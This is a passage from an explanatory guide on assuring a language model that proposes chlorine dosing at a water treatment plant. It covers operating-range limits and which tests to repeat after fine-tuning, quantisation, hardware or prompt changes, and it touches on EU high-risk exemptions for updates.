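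These limits also keep the model from helping in unfamiliar conditions, which is much of what supporters of language models hope for. When a chemical spill upstream produces water outside the tested range, the software suspends the model and people take over. In the fairly familiar conditions that remain, a formula linking chlorine to temperature and cloudiness might do just as well. The developers should test such a formula on the same cases, and the assessor should expect them to explain why they didn't install it. A larger model might make fewer harmful proposals, but it would have to meet the same claims, with the same dosing tests and protective valve.

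### Retesting after a change

Dividing the case into claims also shows which evidence remains valid after an update. If the company replaces the model, the dosing tests and the design of the protection remain valid, but the claim about harmful proposals loses its basis. If the company had relied on 7.5 years of experience instead of the range limit, every update would raise doubt about whether that experience still applied.

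| Change | What may differ | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Any answer, including on subjects absent from the new examples | All fault cases, security tests, live proposals without action, and operator trials if the explanations have changed |
| Quantisation | Any answer | All fault cases with the quantised file, especially those where the model was close to another choice |
| New processor or model-running software | Speed, and occasionally the answer through rounding | Slowest response times, fallback after a late answer, a replay of recorded cases, and any proof about the model's decisions |
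| New prompt or data summary | Any answer | All fault cases, including missing and contradictory readings |
| New dosing pump or water source | The plant itself | Hazard analysis, dosing tests, simulator, operating limits and then the fault cases |

A replay should compare individual decisions as well as the average score. A quantised model that agreed with the original on all 300 recorded cases could still differ on up to 1% of similar cases, or about one a day at 96 decisions a day. Most such differences would be harmless changes of 0.1 in the setpoint, but the developers would have to show this. They also need new cases for each update, because repeatedly correcting a model against the same 300 faults will eventually fit it to those faults.

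In the EU, an update may also have legal consequences. A high-risk system already in service before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing the model would probably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether quantising it would. The exemption gives operators a reason to keep an old model even when a newer version fixes a known flaw. An assessor should therefore ask in advance who decides on updates and how long the plant may keep running a version with a known fault.
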